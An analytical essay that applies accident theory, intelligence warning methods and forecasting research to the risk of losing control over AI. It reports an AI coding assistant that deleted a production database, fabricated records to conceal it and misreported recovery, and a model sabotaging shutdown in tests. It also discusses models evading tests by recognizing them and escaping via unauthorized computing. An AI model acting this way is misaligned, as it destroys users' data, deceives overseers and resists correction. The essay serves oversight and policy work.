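The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, so the operators thought it had closed. They misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that some systems are both *complex*, so small faults interact in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, so one fault leads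 to the next before anyone can step in. He thought serious accidents in such systems were rare but unavoidable. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

Other scholars were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with few accidents, and credited the low accident rate to backup systems, constant training, learning from mistakes and leaders who put safety first. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to favor the optimists, but Sagan found a disturbing number of close calls.

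Around midnight on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. The guard shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm ring the bell that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. They were heading down the runway when an officer drove out, flashing the car's lights, to stop them.

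The alarm was a safety measure. Sagan found that such measures could create new dangers, and that organizational politics made it harder to learn from those dangers. Officers had careers and reputations to protect, so they had reason to play down a close call or blame a subordinate.

AI developers run systems with both of Perrow's features. Nobody can fully predict how a large model will respond to a new situation, and an agent can take hundreds of steps before a person reads the first one. The Institute for Security and Technology describes an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025, during a freeze on changes. The assistant then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery.

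Sagan's points about politics apply directly. A developer that admits a close call may lose customers or attract regulators, and companies that already cut corners to keep up with each other have little reason to share what they learn. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of advanced models should report. Sagan's history suggests that companies will interpret "critical" narrowly unless reporting an incident hurts them less than staying silent.

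His work is also a reason to be careful when estimating how much protection several safeguards give together. If three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous acts, only 0.1% of those acts get past all three. But if a shared weakness defeats all three checks in 5% of cases, about 5% get past, and adding a fourth check with the same weakness hardly helps. Checks on an AI model could share such a weakness if the model can recognize when it is being tested.

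*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each process, and look for ways each control could fail. The paper's example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The paper doesn't try to solve alignment, and it leaves open whether the method would work for AGI.

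Accident researchers learn from close calls because a close call and a disaster often have the same causes and differ by luck. But a misaligned system, unlike a stuck valve, might wait to act until fewer people are watching, so a fall in close calls could mean either that the system has become safer or that it has become better at hiding. Accident research is still useful because people decide how strong the safeguards are, and it helps explain why organizations let them weaken.

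### Warning signs of something that has never happened

American intelligence agencies developed *indications and warning* after the Second World War to detect preparations for an attack, such as troop deployments. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology adapted the method to loss of control over AI. An *indicator* is a behavior that analysts decide in advance to look for, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred.

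The institute drew on expert discussions and two crisis exercises. It considered both a system that breaks through its safeguards and a society that gradually hands over decisions until it can't take them back. The seven indicators it chose are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that only looked right in training, and losing alignment over time. It reports that all seven have already appeared in some form. In tests by Palisade Research, for example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

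| Level | What analysts would see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | A consistent pattern of incidents across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

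In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), coauthor Ritika Verma explained that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the problem. The levels are hard to apply. The deleted database was an isolated incident, which suggests level 2. But the case has most of the features of level 4, because it involved concealment and real damage, and the institute linked the assistant's behavior to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The institute takes no position on the current level.

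Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions of loss of control could lead officials to raise false alarms over small failures or miss early signs of large ones. They distinguish *deviation*, which is relatively easy to contain, from *bounded* loss of control, which is very difficult to contain, and *strict* loss of control, such as human extinction.

It is even less clear who must act. Each military alert level requires specific actions from particular commanders, but the institute's levels assign no actions to anyone, and the institute left concrete remedies to later publications. The developer will often see the evidence first and may have the most to lose by reporting it. A bipartisan Senate bill from September 2025 would at least have the Energy Department evaluate the risk. The institute also warns that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use and may act faster than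 people can respond.

Choosing indicators for an event without precedent is a separate problem. Analysts who expect an invasion can study which signs came before past invasions, but for a permanent loss of control, analysts can only count how often a sign appears without a catastrophe following.

Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that harmless models show a certain kind of deception 30% of the time. If dangerous models show it 90% of the time, seeing it raises the probability that the model is dangerous to about 14%. If dangerous models are careful and show it only 10% of the time, seeing it lowers the probability to about 2%. Analysts have no record of past cases to show which of these two rates is right.

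Cold War analysts had no past nuclear attack between nuclear powers to study, but they could still work out what one would require, such as preparing missiles and dispersing bombers. The same reasoning can help in choosing warning signs for misaligned AI. A dangerous system may never be caught lying, but it needs computers to keep running outside its developer's control. Unauthorized access to computing power is therefore a better sign of an escape than deception is. Monitoring for such access wouldn't reveal a system that already had all the access it needed, or a society that was giving up control voluntarily. To detect a voluntary loss of control, a government could track how many of its offices can still do their work without AI.

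### How far to trust expert judgment

Without past cases, governments have to rely on judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested 82,361 predictions from 284 political experts over almost 20 years, according to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*. About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that experts typically divided their confidence among three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. They barely beat a rule that gave each outcome an equal chance, and did worse than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue. They did much better than undergraduates, but no better in their own specialties than outside them. *Foxes*, who combined many ideas, did better than *hedgehogs*, who explained everything with one idea. After a surprise,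 foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

Tetlock also found that considering detailed scenarios can inflate experts' probability estimates. He asked them whether Canada would break up, and then asked about detailed ways events might unfold. The probabilities of the detailed outcomes should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and foxes' totals averaged 2.09. Scenario exercises about losing control of AI may likewise raise participants' estimates just by making the event easier to imagine.

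Tetlock himself rejects the popular conclusion that experts do no better than random guessing. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose variables that change slowly but often enough to score.

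They also note that people tend to underestimate how risk builds up. A constant 4% chance each year comes to about one in three over ten years, which is roughly the 33% median for loss of control in *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey of 111 security experts. An official might find the yearly figure much less alarming, although it describes the same risk.

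In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested the kind of people who might have to act on a warning. At four military education programs, 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners made 63,130 judgments. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

| What officials answered | How often the statement was true |
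|---|---|
| 90% chance | 58% |
| 10% chance | 32% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% |
| "Remote chance" | 12% |

Officials were wrong more than a quarter of the time even when they were completely certain, and their forecasts were more overconfident than their judgments about the present. Friedman scored accuracy on a scale where lower is better. Officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest. The training helped, but both groups would have done better by answering "50%" to every question, which scores 0.250.

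The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement Friedman gave them was true. For example, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. Asking people how likely AI is to escape human control may therefore produce a higher estimate of that risk than asking how likely people are to keep control.

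These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better in their real work. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that the analysts were underconfident.

We can't tell from Tetlock's or Friedman's work whether 33% is too high or too low an estimate for loss of control. Researchers measure calibration by comparing many forecasts with what happened, and we have no set of similar cases involving advanced AI. Friedman advises officials to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than 10%. That may suit the mix of statements in his survey, but it would give far too high a probability for an asteroid strike next year.

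Tetlock's finding that extrapolating simple trends beats expert forecasts doesn't help either, because the trends conflict. No AI system has permanently escaped human control, which suggests that none soon will. But AI systems keep getting more capable, which suggests that controlling them will get harder. Choosing between these trends takes knowledge of how the systems work, which neither study tested.

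Forecasts of smaller events could help test whose judgment about an AI catastrophe to trust. Officials, IR scholars and AI researchers could each estimate the chance that, within a year, a developer will report that a model ran for a week on computers it had no permission to use. A year later, anyone could check which group had done best. A good record on such questions wouldn't guarantee good judgment about a catastrophe, but it would be better evidence of good judgment than a job title is.
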